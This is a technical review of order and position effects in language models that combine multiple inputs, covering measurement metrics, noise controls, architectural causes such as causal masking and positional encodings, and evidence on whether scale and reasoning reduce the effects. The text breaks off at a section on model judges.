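# Order effects when one model combines the outputs of many others

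## What an order effect is and how it is measured

A large language model reads its input as one long sequence of text. Many systems give such a model several texts at once, written by different people or by other models, and ask for a single summary, answer, verdict or decision. A model in this role is a synthesizer. An order effect is a change in the synthesizer's output that comes only from rearranging inputs whose order carries no information. For example, if a synthesizer recommends funding a grant application after reading three referees' reports, but reliably recommends rejection when the same reports arrive in reverse order, the order has decided the outcome.

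Order effects matter most in four settings. In summarization, the synthesizer reads many documents, such as product reviews or news stories, and writes one summary. In an ensemble, several models (or several runs of one model) answer the same question, and the synthesizer combines their answers into one. In a debate, the synthesizer reads the opposing sides' arguments and names a winner. In orchestration, the synthesizer assigns parts of a task to other models working as agents, collects their reports and decides what to do next.

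The prompt has the same shape in all four. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, write it as a question q and K segments of text, s₁ to s_K, which a function φ joins into one input:

x_π = φ(q, s_π(1), s_π(2), …, s_π(K))

Here π is a permutation, or one particular order, of the segments. The segments have no natural order, but the prompt has to list them in one. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) points out that software usually chooses this order rather than the user. The software may be, for example, a search engine that ranks results or a scheduler that files agents' reports as they finish.

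A change in a model's output counts as an order effect only if the order of the inputs carries no information. The order of emails in a chain does carry information, so a model that reads the chain differently when someone scrambles it is behaving correctly. In a set of 70 questions about groups of images, Paruchuri and colleagues found that 52 referred to an image by its position (as in "the second picture"), so they excluded those 52 from the flip rates they reported for image order.

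*Primacy* is extra influence for inputs that come early, and *recency* is extra influence for inputs that come late. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) traces both to 1980s research on questionnaires, in which people favoured the first or the last option depending on the task. For language models, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave an early definition of position bias as a tendency to favour certain positions over others, and found that most of the models it tested as judges favoured the first answer.

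The same work described verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. This is a *salience effect*, in which an input gains influence because of its length, tone, label or source name rather than its content. *FairJudge* (2026) adds formatting to the list. Rearranging the inputs separates salience effects from primacy, because a salience effect follows the text to its new position, while primacy favors whichever text comes first.

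In *parallel combination*, the authors or agents work independently and the synthesizer then reads all their outputs together. In *sequential exchange*, each agent contributes after reading the earlier contributions, so order changes what the agents say as well as how the synthesizer reads it. For example, in a debate where the second speaker rebuts the first, swapping the two speeches on the page puts the rebuttal before the argument it rebuts, and rerunning the debate with the other side opening produces new speeches. Neither test isolates the effect of reading order as cleanly as shuffling independent reports does.

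### Permutation invariance and five measures

Permutation invariance is the property of giving the same output for every order of the same inputs. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, a study of models that pick one option from a list, state it in two strengths. The strict form requires the same probability for every option a under every pair of orders:

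p(a | x, π) = p(a | x, π′) for all a, π and π′

The weaker form requires only that the most probable option stay the same. A model that gives the same option 90% probability in one order and 60% in another fails the strict form but passes the weaker one. Li and colleagues use an even looser standard, which requires only that accuracy over a whole test stay about the same. On a two-question test, a model that gets one question right only in the first order and the other right only in the second scores 50% both times, even though both answers changed.

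Two summaries can differ in wording but agree in content, so measuring order effects in summaries requires some judgement about what counts as the same output. When Paruchuri and colleagues had a second model compare free-form answers by meaning instead of raw wording, the apparent rate of change fell by 10 to 90 percentage points, depending on the model and the test.

A hypothetical test illustrates the usual measures. It has four questions, each with three candidate answers. The synthesizer sees each question three times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. If it gets a question wrong more than once, it picks the same wrong answer each time.

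| | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Correct answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | right | right | wrong |
| Question 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The position gap below follows Li and colleagues, and the other four measures follow Liu and colleagues.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
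|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | right answers ÷ (questions × orders) | 6 ÷ 12 = 50% |
| Worst-case accuracy | questions right in every order ÷ questions | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Accuracy retention | worst-case accuracy ÷ average accuracy | 25 ÷ 50 = 50% |
| Position gap | accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst | 75 − 25 = 50 points |
| Flip rate | pairs of orders with different answers ÷ all pairs, averaged over questions | (0 + ⅔ + ⅔ + 0) ÷ 4 = 33% |

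These measures can disagree. The synthesizer gives the same wrong answer to question 4 every time, so that question never flips, and a low flip rate therefore does not mean the synthesizer is accurate. If question 3 were changed so that the synthesizer got it right only when the correct answer came third, accuracy would be 50% at every position and the position gap would fall to zero, but the flip rate would still be 33% and worst-case accuracy would still be 25%. The gap would be zero because the synthesizer would favor early answers on one question and late answers on another, and these effects would cancel in the average.

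Real judges can lean towards the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) had models choose the better of two answers, twelve times in each order. For one model on one dataset, 30% of pairs showed a lean to the first answer and 33% a lean to the second. The net lean was therefore close to zero, even though only 37% of pairs got the same verdict in both orders. For this reason, *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, separately measures how consistent a judge is across positions and whether its preferences favour one side.

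"Flip rate" also has more than one definition. The table uses the share of pairs of orders that disagree. Paruchuri and colleagues count a question as flipped if any of six orders changes the answer, and *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) does the same over a full set of rotations. This any-change count gives 50% on the invented test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses the share of trials that fall outside the majority answer, which would give 17%. The pairwise and any-change counts agree when there are two orders and no ties are allowed, as in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where swapping two candidates reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts across four judges. Testing more orders can raise an any-change count but never lower it, so a figure from six orders is not comparable with a figure from two.

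Nobody can test every order of a long list, since even ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders. Liu and colleagues test K orders for K options, arranged so that every option appears once in every position. They note that the true worst case over all orders may be lower than the one they find, but not higher. The choice of orders matters as well as their number. Many tests rotate the list (ABC, BCA, CAB), which also puts every item in every position, but *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows that rotation can miss order effects. Suppose A gains from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. Each of the three rotations satisfies exactly two of those conditions, so the output looks stable, but the reversed list CBA satisfies only one. In the paper's tests of seven models on multiple-choice questions with six options, rotations missed 5% to 14% of the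 variation due to order.

### Repeated runs of one order also disagree

Language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A flip between two orders may therefore have nothing to do with order. The remedy is a control that repeats one order as many times as the test used different ones:

order excess = flip rate across different orders − flip rate across repeats of one order

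Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control on two Gemini models. On medical questions with shuffled evidence passages, Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 20% of questions across six orders and on 11% across six repeats of a single order. The excess is 9 points, less than half the raw figure. For Gemini-Flash 3, the excess was 6 points (21% against 15%). Both models ran at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness. Subtracting the repeat rate estimates the excess over a whole test, but it cannot show which individual changes came from order and which from noise. The result can be negative when noise dominates.

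The order effect that remains after subtracting the repeat rate varies widely from model to model. Ok and colleagues asked three closed OpenAI models the same multiple-choice questions again, in the same order and in new ones. For gpt-6.1-sol, 1.7% of answers changed on a repeat and 1.6% on a reorder. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only gpt-6-luna showed a clear excess, with 16.8% changing on a repeat and 21.0% on a reorder. Its any-change flip rate over four orders was 34.2%, and subtracting the two-call repeat rate from that would attribute 17 points to order instead of 4.

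*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model built for choosing between options. Identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, but swapping the two options changed the winner in nearly 9% of pairs, so noise explains little of these changes.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten models rate 200 film-review sentences on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and reversed the scale's numbering. In six models, the reversal changed significantly more answers than repeating the same prompt did. They argue that noise hides the effect in the other four, because all ten models changed answers after the reversal when set to always pick the most probable word, a setting they treat as free of randomness. The Gemini control gives some reason to doubt that it is, at least for models run on a company's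 servers. A small effect in the other four models would also have been easy to miss with only 200 sentences.

In Yagubyan's experiment, two older OpenAI judges departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of repeated trials. The experiment also randomized which answer came first, so this figure reflects both noise and order effects.

Weak models raise a related difficulty, because errors alone produce flips. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) handles it with a baseline for four-option questions. Take a model with flip rate F, and replace each of its answers with a random option with probability r. The new flip rate is

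(1 − r)² × F + 0.75 × (1 − (1 − r)²)

With F and r both at 10%, it comes to 22%, so the flip rate has more than doubled even though sensitivity to order has not increased. Two small models compressed to 4-bit precision flipped about 5 percentage points less often than this baseline predicts, so their extra errors more than accounted for their extra flips.

Flips are also more common when the competing inputs are nearly equal in quality or support. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between a model's two most probable options and found that a small gap predicted flips well, even among questions the model got wrong in every order. The same synthesizer will therefore have a higher flip rate on a test full of close calls than on one with obvious winners.

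### A best-minus-worst gap can never be negative

The position gap is the highest accuracy at any position minus the lowest. Even if the true accuracies are equal, the measured ones will differ by chance, and because the gap cannot be negative, these errors do not cancel out on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that this and several similar measures of disparity between groups are too high on average, especially when the groups are small.

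*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) calculates how large a gap to expect between groups that have the same true error rate. The paper is about moderation software across languages, but the same arithmetic applies here. With a true error rate of 10% in every group and 100 cases per group, the expected gap is 6.9 points for five groups and 9.2 points for ten. Increasing the sample to 400 cases per group reduces the ten-group gap only to 4.6 points. The usual confidence interval, computed by resampling the data, does not help, because in the paper's simulations it never included the true gap of zero.

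Those figures overstate the danger for most position tests, because these tests move the correct item around within the same questions, so a deterministic model with no order effect would score the same at every position. The shuffle in *PowerBench* (2026), also designed for languages, gives a better estimate. Applied to positions, it randomly reassigns each question's right and wrong marks among the positions, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect by chance.

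In the original four-question table, questions 1 and 4 have the same marks in every position, so shuffling moves only the marks for questions 2 and 3. In one shuffle in three, those marks cancel and the gap is zero. In the other two, the gap is 50 points, the same as observed. The average gap expected by chance is therefore 33 points, and four questions are far too few to establish that position matters. The shuffle tests only for a position preference shared by many questions, and it does not remove the flips within individual questions.

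Worst-case accuracy has the same weakness in reverse, because random variation between runs lowers it even when order has no effect. Suppose a synthesizer has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly on each independent run, whatever the order. Over ten orders, it will get all ten right on about 60% of questions (0.95 to the tenth power). The 35-point drop could be mistaken for an order effect, but ten runs of a single order would produce the same drop.

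### An invented example: three monitors and an alarm

Small differences in weight matter most near a threshold. In an invented example, three monitors report the risk that something is wrong with a system as 70%, 10% and 10%. A synthesizer combines the reports, and an alarm sounds if the result reaches 28%. Weighting the monitors equally gives (70 + 10 + 10) ÷ 3 = 30%, so the alarm should sound.

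This synthesizer has a primacy effect, giving the first report a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. With the high report first, the result is 0.5 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 40%, and the alarm sounds. With the high report second, the result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 10 = 25%. The result is also 25% with the high report third. The alarm does not sound when the high report is second or third, although the evidence is the same.

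The average of 40, 25 and 25 is 30, which is the fair answer, so someone who checked only the average output over many shuffles would find nothing wrong. But two out of three individual runs would miss the alarm, so worst-case accuracy on this case is zero.

Whether order changes the decision depends on how close the fair mean is to the threshold. If the two low reports stay at 10%, the alarm never sounds when the high report is below 46% and always sounds when it is 82% or more. From 46% up to 64%, the fair mean is below the threshold, but putting the high report first causes a false alarm. From 64% up to 82%, the alarm should sound, but it does so only if the high report comes first.

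Researchers disagree about where such weights come from. Some attribute them to the model's architecture, in particular causal attention, which lets each word draw only on the words before it. Others think order effects are a weakness that disappears as models improve. A third group thinks the procedure creates them, through the way a system collects the inputs, arranges them and prompts the model for a result.

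## The view that order effects are built into how language models read

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. On the architectural view, two parts of a transformer make order dependence the default. The causal mask prevents the model from using later words when it processes a given word, and the position encoding marks each word's place in the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that every other operation in a transformer treats a piece of text the same way wherever it appears, so any effect of order must come through the mask or the position encoding.

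### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every token's numbers with information from other tokens, through an operation called attention:

1. From each token's numbers, the layer computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value.
2. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens it may draw on. A better match gives a higher score.
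3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the tokens' values using these weights, and adds the result to the token's old numbers.

In "The bridge closed because it was unsafe", for example, a layer might update "it" with a high weight on "bridge", so that the numbers for "it" carry information about the bridge. The layer adds the result to the old numbers instead of replacing them, which is called a *residual connection*. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the numbers for the last token.

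The causal mask applies in step 2 and lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy that token from the text ahead. With neither a mask nor a position encoding, attention would be a weighted average over an unordered set, and shuffling the inputs would not change it.

### The first document gets nothing from the others

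Suppose a synthesizer reads three documents about a bridge. Document A gives the bridge's load limit as 40 tonnes. Document B reports that the survey behind that limit used a faulty sensor. Document C gives a new measurement of 25 tonnes.

In the order A, B, C, the model computes its representations of A's tokens from A alone, B's from A and B, and C's from all three. The representation of "40 tonnes" can't reflect B's warning, however many layers the model has, because B comes later. In the order B, C, A, it can.

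The answer comes after all three documents, so the model can use every document when writing it and can still connect the warning with the figure in either order. Because of the mask, order always changes the computation, but it doesn't necessarily change the answer. The model would be strictly permutation invariant only if training made the internal differences cancel out exactly.

A similar problem arises when the question comes after the documents, because the model then processes every document without it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried putting the question both before and after the material. When models had to look up one of 300 random codes, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst accuracy from 45.6% to 100%. It barely changed the effect of position when models answered questions from documents. Missing context can therefore cause position failures, but a missing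 question does not explain the ones they found with documents. PINE, the remedy Wang and colleagues propose, goes further by letting information pass between documents in both directions.

### Position encodings favour nearby text

ALiBi, a common position encoding, lowers each score in step 2 in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. This multiplies the weight of a token d places back by e^(−md), where m sets how strongly distance lowers the score. If m is 0.01, a token 500 places back gets less than 1% of the weight of an equally good match right next to the token being updated.

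Another, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Different parts of the query and key rotate at different speeds. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that if a model relies on the slowest parts, the weight falls roughly as e^(−cd²θ²), where d is the distance in tokens, c is a constant and the rotation θ is about 1/10,000 per token. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, d²θ² is only 0.01, so RoPE weakens distant links much less than ALiBi does.

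Distance decay may not be RoPE's main function. Google DeepMind's *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) examined a trained model, Gemma 7B, and found that it used the fastest rotations to build attention patterns based on position. The model relied far more on the slowest rotations, which the researchers suspect carry meaning.

### Stacked layers favour early text

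The mask's advantage for early text grows with each layer. Suppose each of the three documents is a single token, and every token attends equally to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, C's token is a third A, a third B and a third C. The second layer averages the three tokens again, but now A's token is all A, B's is half A and C's is a third A. This raises A's share of C's token to (1 + ½ + ⅓) ÷ 3 = 61%.

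The table continues this calculation, and repeats it with a residual connection that keeps half of each token's old numbers at every layer.

| Layers | Shares of A, B and C, attention only | Shares of A, B and C, with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 4 | 89%, 10%, 1% | 56%, 24%, 20% |

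With attention alone, A comes to dominate the other tokens. Wu and colleagues prove that in any network with a causal mask and no residual connections, the first token's share of every other token approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text, provided the network's weights stay within fixed bounds. This happens because step 3 never produces an attention weight of exactly zero, so every later token draws partly on the first, which can draw only on itself.

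Position encodings have the opposite effect, favouring recent text. For a penalty like ALiBi's, with strength m, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token lies about t ÷ (e^m − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers. With m at 0.1, that is about 300 tokens back in a network of 32 layers and about 600 in one of 64. A stronger penalty therefore shifts influence towards recent text, while more layers shift it towards early text. In their experiments, small networks had to find the one item in a list of eight that matched a query. Deeper networks were more biased towards the start of the list, even when training placed the match in every position equally often.

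Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, makes the strongest case that the architecture is responsible. Chowdhury derives a formula for the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through a long text, in a network of H layers with evenly spread attention and no residual connections:

influence(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) ÷ (H−1)!

With one layer, every position has the same influence. With two layers, a token 10% of the way through the input has 22 times the influence of a token 90% of the way through, and with four layers the ratio exceeds 10,000. Residual connections add a separate peak at the last token, which makes the curve U-shaped.

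Chowdhury then measured influence in real networks by calculating how much a tiny change to each token would change the final output. Before training, a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights already showed the U-shape, and the curve looked almost identical with RoPE switched off. The peak was about 100 times as high as the lowest point before training and about 1,000 times as high after training.

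However, the late peak in the theory is at the very last token, which in a synthesizer's prompt is usually part of the instructions, not the last document. In the trained model, the peak had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the text, which could include the last document if the instructions after it are short. Chowdhury also notes that this kind of influence does not directly measure accuracy.

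Real models do not collapse onto the first token, a discrepancy that Wu and colleagues left as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, resolve it by measuring how strongly each layer's attention changes the numbers it receives. They compared predicted and measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. The error fell from 0.62 for the attention-only theory to 0.09 for theirs, on a scale where 1 would mean placing all the influence at the wrong end of the text. They also strengthened or weakened attention in six models, and their theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in primacy or recency in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the architecture shapes influence, but they leave the connection between influence and mistakes on tasks for future work.

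### Attention sinks

In many attention heads, the first few tokens of the text, called *attention sinks*, receive most of the attention despite carrying little meaning. Wu and colleagues' theory attributes this to the first token being the only one that every other token can attend to. When a mask lets all tokens attend to a whole opening passage, the theory predicts sinks throughout that passage, as earlier experiments had found.

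Sinks seem to be involved in primacy, though a sink on the first token does not by itself favour the first document, because a synthesizer's prompt usually opens with instructions. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models to recall lists of 64 words, then disrupted attention in the layers with strong sinks. The models became worse at recalling whole lists, especially the first word, but hardly changed at recalling only the last few words. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage.

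### The U-shaped curve and later tests

The best-known evidence of position effects predates most of this theory. In their 2023 experiment, Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and they moved it through the list. With 20 passages, two of the models scored as follows:

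| Position of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was given no passages. Its position gap was 22 points, while Claude-1.3's was about 4, so the size of the effect already varied widely between models.

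Liu and colleagues also tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input without a causal mask and applies one only when writing. On inputs no longer than those it was trained on, its position gap was just 1.9 points, as the architectural view would predict. On longer inputs the U-shape appeared, so the U-shape does not depend on a causal mask over the documents.

Later tests found position effects in many settings, but the curve was not always the same. *HELMET* (2024) used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with material near the end. On long inputs, many did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) comes closer to a synthesizer's task. It gave models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative one, and the negative review had more influence in first or last place than in the middle. *Boosting Instruction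 Following at Scale* (2025) tested lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and whether models followed it.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) repeated the 2023 experiment on one model and again found that position had an effect. When the answer came first, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 made almost no difference, which suggests that position mattered more than the number of documents.

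The effect of position also depends on the surrounding text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. When other problems with worked solutions surrounded it, one model's accuracy was 94 points lower with the problem in the middle than at the end, while other models' accuracy did not drop. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. Many of these failures therefore came from answering the wrong problem, which is a different difficulty from weighing several documents fairly.

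### Training on texts whose openings matter

Primacy may also come from training data. News stories put the main facts first, search engines put the best results first, and prompts often open with the task. A model trained on such text could learn to give openings more weight, and would then do so even in lists whose order means nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models were treating the passages as ranked search results by shuffling the passages that did not contain the answer and stating in the prompt that the order was random. This slightly lowered accuracy when the answer came first and slightly raised it when the answer came later, but the U-shape remained. They also compared one model, MPT-30B, before and after instruction training. Both versions showed the U-shape, so instruction training could not have been its only source.

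Experiments by Salvatore and colleagues suggest that primacy can arise even when the training data doesn't make openings more important. They trained models from scratch on random lists, in which the first word mattered no more than any other. Models that had to recall the whole list recalled nearly every word, but tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last few words showed recency. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together had a U-shaped accuracy curve.

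The architecture still mattered. A recurrent network, an older design that also reads from left to right, showed primacy on the whole-list task. T5, which reads its input in both directions, was about equally likely to start at any point in the list.

Wu and colleagues' small networks depended more on their training data. They produced a U-shape only when they had a position encoding and training had placed the match first or last. With a causal mask alone, they learned to favour the first position but not the last. Training can evidently create a bias towards either end, but the mask makes a bias towards the start easier to learn.

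### Early choices without early attention

One version of the architectural view is that models favour certain positions because they give them more attention. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found that attention weights followed a pattern similar to accuracy in a task with 50 codes to search, and concluded that these weights largely caused the position bias.

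Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, found a case that does not fit this view. They asked models to pick one correct option from lists of 5 to 160. On a question-answering test with 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly across the list, and Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later options. Yet both models' choices were concentrated near the start. Reversing the options' numbering did not remove this skew, so it was not simply a preference for low numbers.

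In a further test, they left out the right option to find which wrong one Llama-3.1-8B rated highest, then inserted the right one at different points. The later they inserted it, the more often the model still chose that wrong option. Long prompts were not the main problem either, because adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text did not reproduce the steep drop in accuracy that came with more options.

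These results count against explaining the bias by attention weights alone, but they are compatible with Wu and colleagues' theory. In the bridge example, every token spread its attention evenly, and document A still had 61% of the influence after two layers. Llama-3.1-8B's even attention could favour early options in the same way. For Phi-4-mini, the build-up over layers would also have to outweigh its attention to later options, and nobody has shown that it does. An option can also influence the output without being chosen, because its content can lead the model to reject it. Lin and colleagues do not claim to have a complete causal explanation.

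### The architecture does not fix the size of the effect

The main objection to the architectural view is that a tendency in the design is a poor guide to how large the effect will be in a trained model. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, show mathematically that neither the causal mask nor residual connections alone force a U-shape. The shape also depends on the trained weights, the data and the way the model produces its output. The bridge calculation is a small example. Its version with residual connections has a U-shape after two or three layers but loses it by the fourth.

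Chowdhury calls the U-shape a "structural inevitability" but leaves open how far training aimed at the middle of the text could overcome it. Some evidence suggests that such training can help a lot. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, on questions whose answers depended on short passages anywhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model lost much less information from the middle, and the improvement came entirely from the training data.

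General training on long texts can also help. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B during such training. At first the model was worst at predicting answers whose source lay 30% to 80% of the way through the text, and this weakness shrank as training continued.

The most direct evidence for this comes from Liu and colleagues' comparisons of models with the same architecture. Instruction training reduced MPT-30B's position gap from nearly 10 points to about 4. Further training reduced the gap from 20 points to 10 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter version.

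## The view that stronger models and longer reasoning remove them

Further training can shrink a model's position gap without any change to its architecture. Optimists think order effects are a weakness of small or old models. They expect the gap to keep shrinking as models get larger and reason for longer before answering, until order effects no longer matter.

Li and colleagues offer the broadest evidence for this view. They tested eight models, ranging in size from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They conclude that scale and step-by-step reasoning both greatly reduce order effects. They describe thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as "nearly immune".

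### Position gaps in eight models

Their first test used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. They ran the whole set with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, then C, then D. They also varied the prompt, adding five example questions with answers, an instruction to think step by step, or both. For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, they used 1,425 questions per language.

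The second test copied the design of the 2023 experiment with Wikipedia passages. Each question came with 20 documents, and the one containing the answer appeared 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The test used 500 questions in each of four languages (the same languages as before, minus Japanese).

The table gives position gaps in percentage points, measured with thinking mode off. The first three columns are for MMLU in English, the fourth averages the other four languages, and the last averages the four languages of the document test.

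| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, other languages | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 18.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
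| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Without them, the gap was 15.3 points, so the examples caused most of the drop. Li and colleagues suggest that some letters may be correct more often than others in such examples, which would teach the model to prefer those letters. The examples also raised the gap of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 from 1.6 points to 10.1.

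Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average of the eight gaps from 8.0 points to 3.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2's gap grew slightly and GPT-5.2's stayed the same. When the prompt also contained examples, GPT-5.2's gap rose from 2.2 points to 8.1.

On documents, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 2.1 points in English, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the 2023 experiment. A gap as small as 2.1 points could be chance. Suppose a model's results on 400 of the 500 questions are the same at every position, and its result on each of the other 100 is a coin toss every time. Its score at each position would have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the expected gap over five positions would be about 2.3 points even with no position effect. But chance can't fully explain the results across the eight models, because most of them still did better with the answer near the start or the end than in the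 middle.

Results from some newer models also support this view. In the repeat test by Ok and colleagues, gpt-6.1-sol changed its answer no more often when the options were reordered than when the same prompt was repeated.

Scale helped less on the document test. Nearly all of the improvement came between the two smallest models. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but the same average gap, 4.1 points.

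The new document test is also easier than the old one. Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random irrelevant documents, whereas the 2023 experiment used passages returned by a search for the question, which were more likely to look relevant. Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English was 6.8 points, less than a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Better training probably explains some of that difference, but the easier documents may also contribute.

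### How reasoning before the answer can help

A model that reasons first can work out the content of its answer before it picks a letter, so a preference for certain letters has less influence on its choice. When the model is given documents, reasoning also lets it write down connections that the causal mask prevented it from making as it first read them. In the bridge example, it could write "the 40-tonne figure came from a faulty survey" even if the warning about the survey came last, and then use that sentence when it answers.

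Li and colleagues found 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly from more positions with thinking mode on than with it off. In 25 of them, the ordinary mode had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. In another 18, it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. The remaining 22 had no clear explanation. These results are encouraging because a synthesizer has to compare conflicting documents, but the sample contains only questions on which thinking helped, so it doesn't show how often thinking made the answers less stable.

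### "Nearly immune" rests on two models

Li and colleagues tested thinking mode only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. V4 already scored almost evenly across positions on the English multiple-choice questions, so thinking had little position bias to reduce, and it slightly lowered the model's accuracy. For multiple choice, the claim that thinking makes models nearly immune to order effects therefore depends mostly on V3.2.

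Scale and ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not remove the order effect for GPT-5.2 in Chinese. Its gap on the multiple-choice questions was 20.8 points, larger than Qwen3-1.7B's 19.5. A poor grasp of Chinese is an unlikely cause, because GPT-5.2's gap on Chinese documents was only 2.7 points. A large gap on these questions is also avoidable, since DeepSeek-V4's was 2.2 points on the same set.

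The choice of MMLU is a further problem. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four models on questions from five MMLU subjects, using every order of the options. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's basic accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model gets so many questions right that its scores at different positions can differ only slightly. Tamba puts all frontier models above the range on standard MMLU and concludes that a missing signal there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

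If a model gets a question right in every order, order doesn't matter for that question. But this robustness doesn't carry over to harder material, and a synthesizer's inputs will often be harder than MMLU.

Developers' results don't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues checked the published results for four recent flagship models and found that none of the main tables included any of the common long-context tests they looked for. They also examined 11 popular long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled the position of a reasoning task, the surrounding text and the total length all at once.

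### Model judges with no answer key

Each question in Li and colleagues' tests has one right answer, but synthesizers often have to make judgements that nobody can mark as right or wrong, such as which of several essays is best.

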